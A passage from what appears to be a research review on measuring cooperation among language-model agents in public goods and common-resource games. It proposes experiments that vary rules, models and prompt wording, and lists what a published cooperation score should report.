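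Even the same unit can mean different things in different games. In *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (2026), ten agents start with 10 tokens each and decide what share of their current wealth to contribute each round, and contributions are tripled. If everyone always gives everything, each agent has 590,490 tokens after ten rounds, so giving half in the last round is a very different decision from giving half of a new 20-token endowment. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) uses single decisions with no history or feedback. In one of its two games, agents contribute tokens to a public good, while in the other they take tokens from a shared resource, so a higher number means less cooperation.

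It is safer to calculate the effect of a rule within each experiment and then compare those effects, as Balliet did for communication between people. This removes differences that equally affect the conditions with and without the rule, but it can't remove interactions. If a rule helps only agents told to be selfish, its average effect across studies will depend on how many studies gave that instruction.

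### Experiments that would separate the three views

Most existing experiments vary the rules, the model or the wording while holding at least one of the others fixed. A direct test would vary all three together, using every combination of six models, two multipliers and six prompts in a single round of the five-agent public goods game. The prompts would state the same rules and goal but differ in format and phrasing. A selfish agent gives nothing when the multiplier is 1.6 but everything when it is 6, because each token given then returns 1.2 to the giver.

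| View | If the multiplier rises from 1.6 to 6 | If only the prompt's wording changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rules view | Nearly all agents switch to giving everything | Little changes |
| Model view | Some models give much more than others at both values | The same models remain the most generous |
| Wording view | Contributions change much less than the incentives do | Contributions change a lot |

In a single round without messages, agents can't influence each other's decisions, so each decision is a separate observation. A hundred decisions per combination would require 7,200 in total, less than 4% of the 200,000 that Han and colleagues collected. Researchers could then add messages, a visible first move or punishment to the same design. Those versions would need many separate groups, because the agents could influence each other.

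Researchers could use GovSim to test more sharply whether agents calculate a sustainable catch or follow the limit stated in the text. In some fishing games, they could state a false limit of 20 tons per agent, twice the sustainable catch, while still explaining how the fish reproduce. Agents that follow the stated limit would empty the lake in the first month, while agents that check it would not.

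The trash result needs a different test. Researchers could run both stories in two forms, asking agents either how much to remove or how much to leave. The story would matter if agents did better with trash in both forms, but it would probably be irrelevant if they did better whenever the helpful answer was a large number.

### What a published score should state

Even a well-designed experiment is hard to use if its report leaves out the rules. *COOP²* adds that success at a task doesn't prove that agents cooperated, since one agent may have done most of the work. A published cooperation score should therefore come with:

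- the full prompt, including the goal and any persona;
- every available action, and which ones count as cooperation;
- the payoffs, and how much an agent gains by defecting;
- who moves when, what each agent sees, and who can send messages;
- the number of rounds, and what agents know about when the game ends;
- the exact model versions, their settings and their partners;
- the number of separate groups, and how much their scores varied;
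- how the program handled replies it couldn't read.

The last item can change a result by itself. Han et al. and Ye et al. both count a reply as defection if the program still can't read it after retrying, so a model that makes formatting mistakes will look less cooperative. Han et al. limit this effect by requiring that such replies make up no more than 2% of decisions.

Ye and colleagues also propose a short "audit card" for each claim. Before looking at the results, researchers would state the claim, choose which parts of the set-up to vary and decide how large a change in the results would overturn the claim. They would then report whether the claim held throughout, held only under certain conditions, depended on details that should be irrelevant, or remained uncertain. Full audits take many runs, so Ye and colleagues suggest stricter audits for claims about policy than for early exploration.

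An adequate short report on Grok might read: "In June 2026, groups of five copies of Grok 3 played 20 rounds without messages or a manager. Each copy was told to maximise its own earnings. The copies contributed at least one token in 4.5% of decisions in one experiment and 16% in another."
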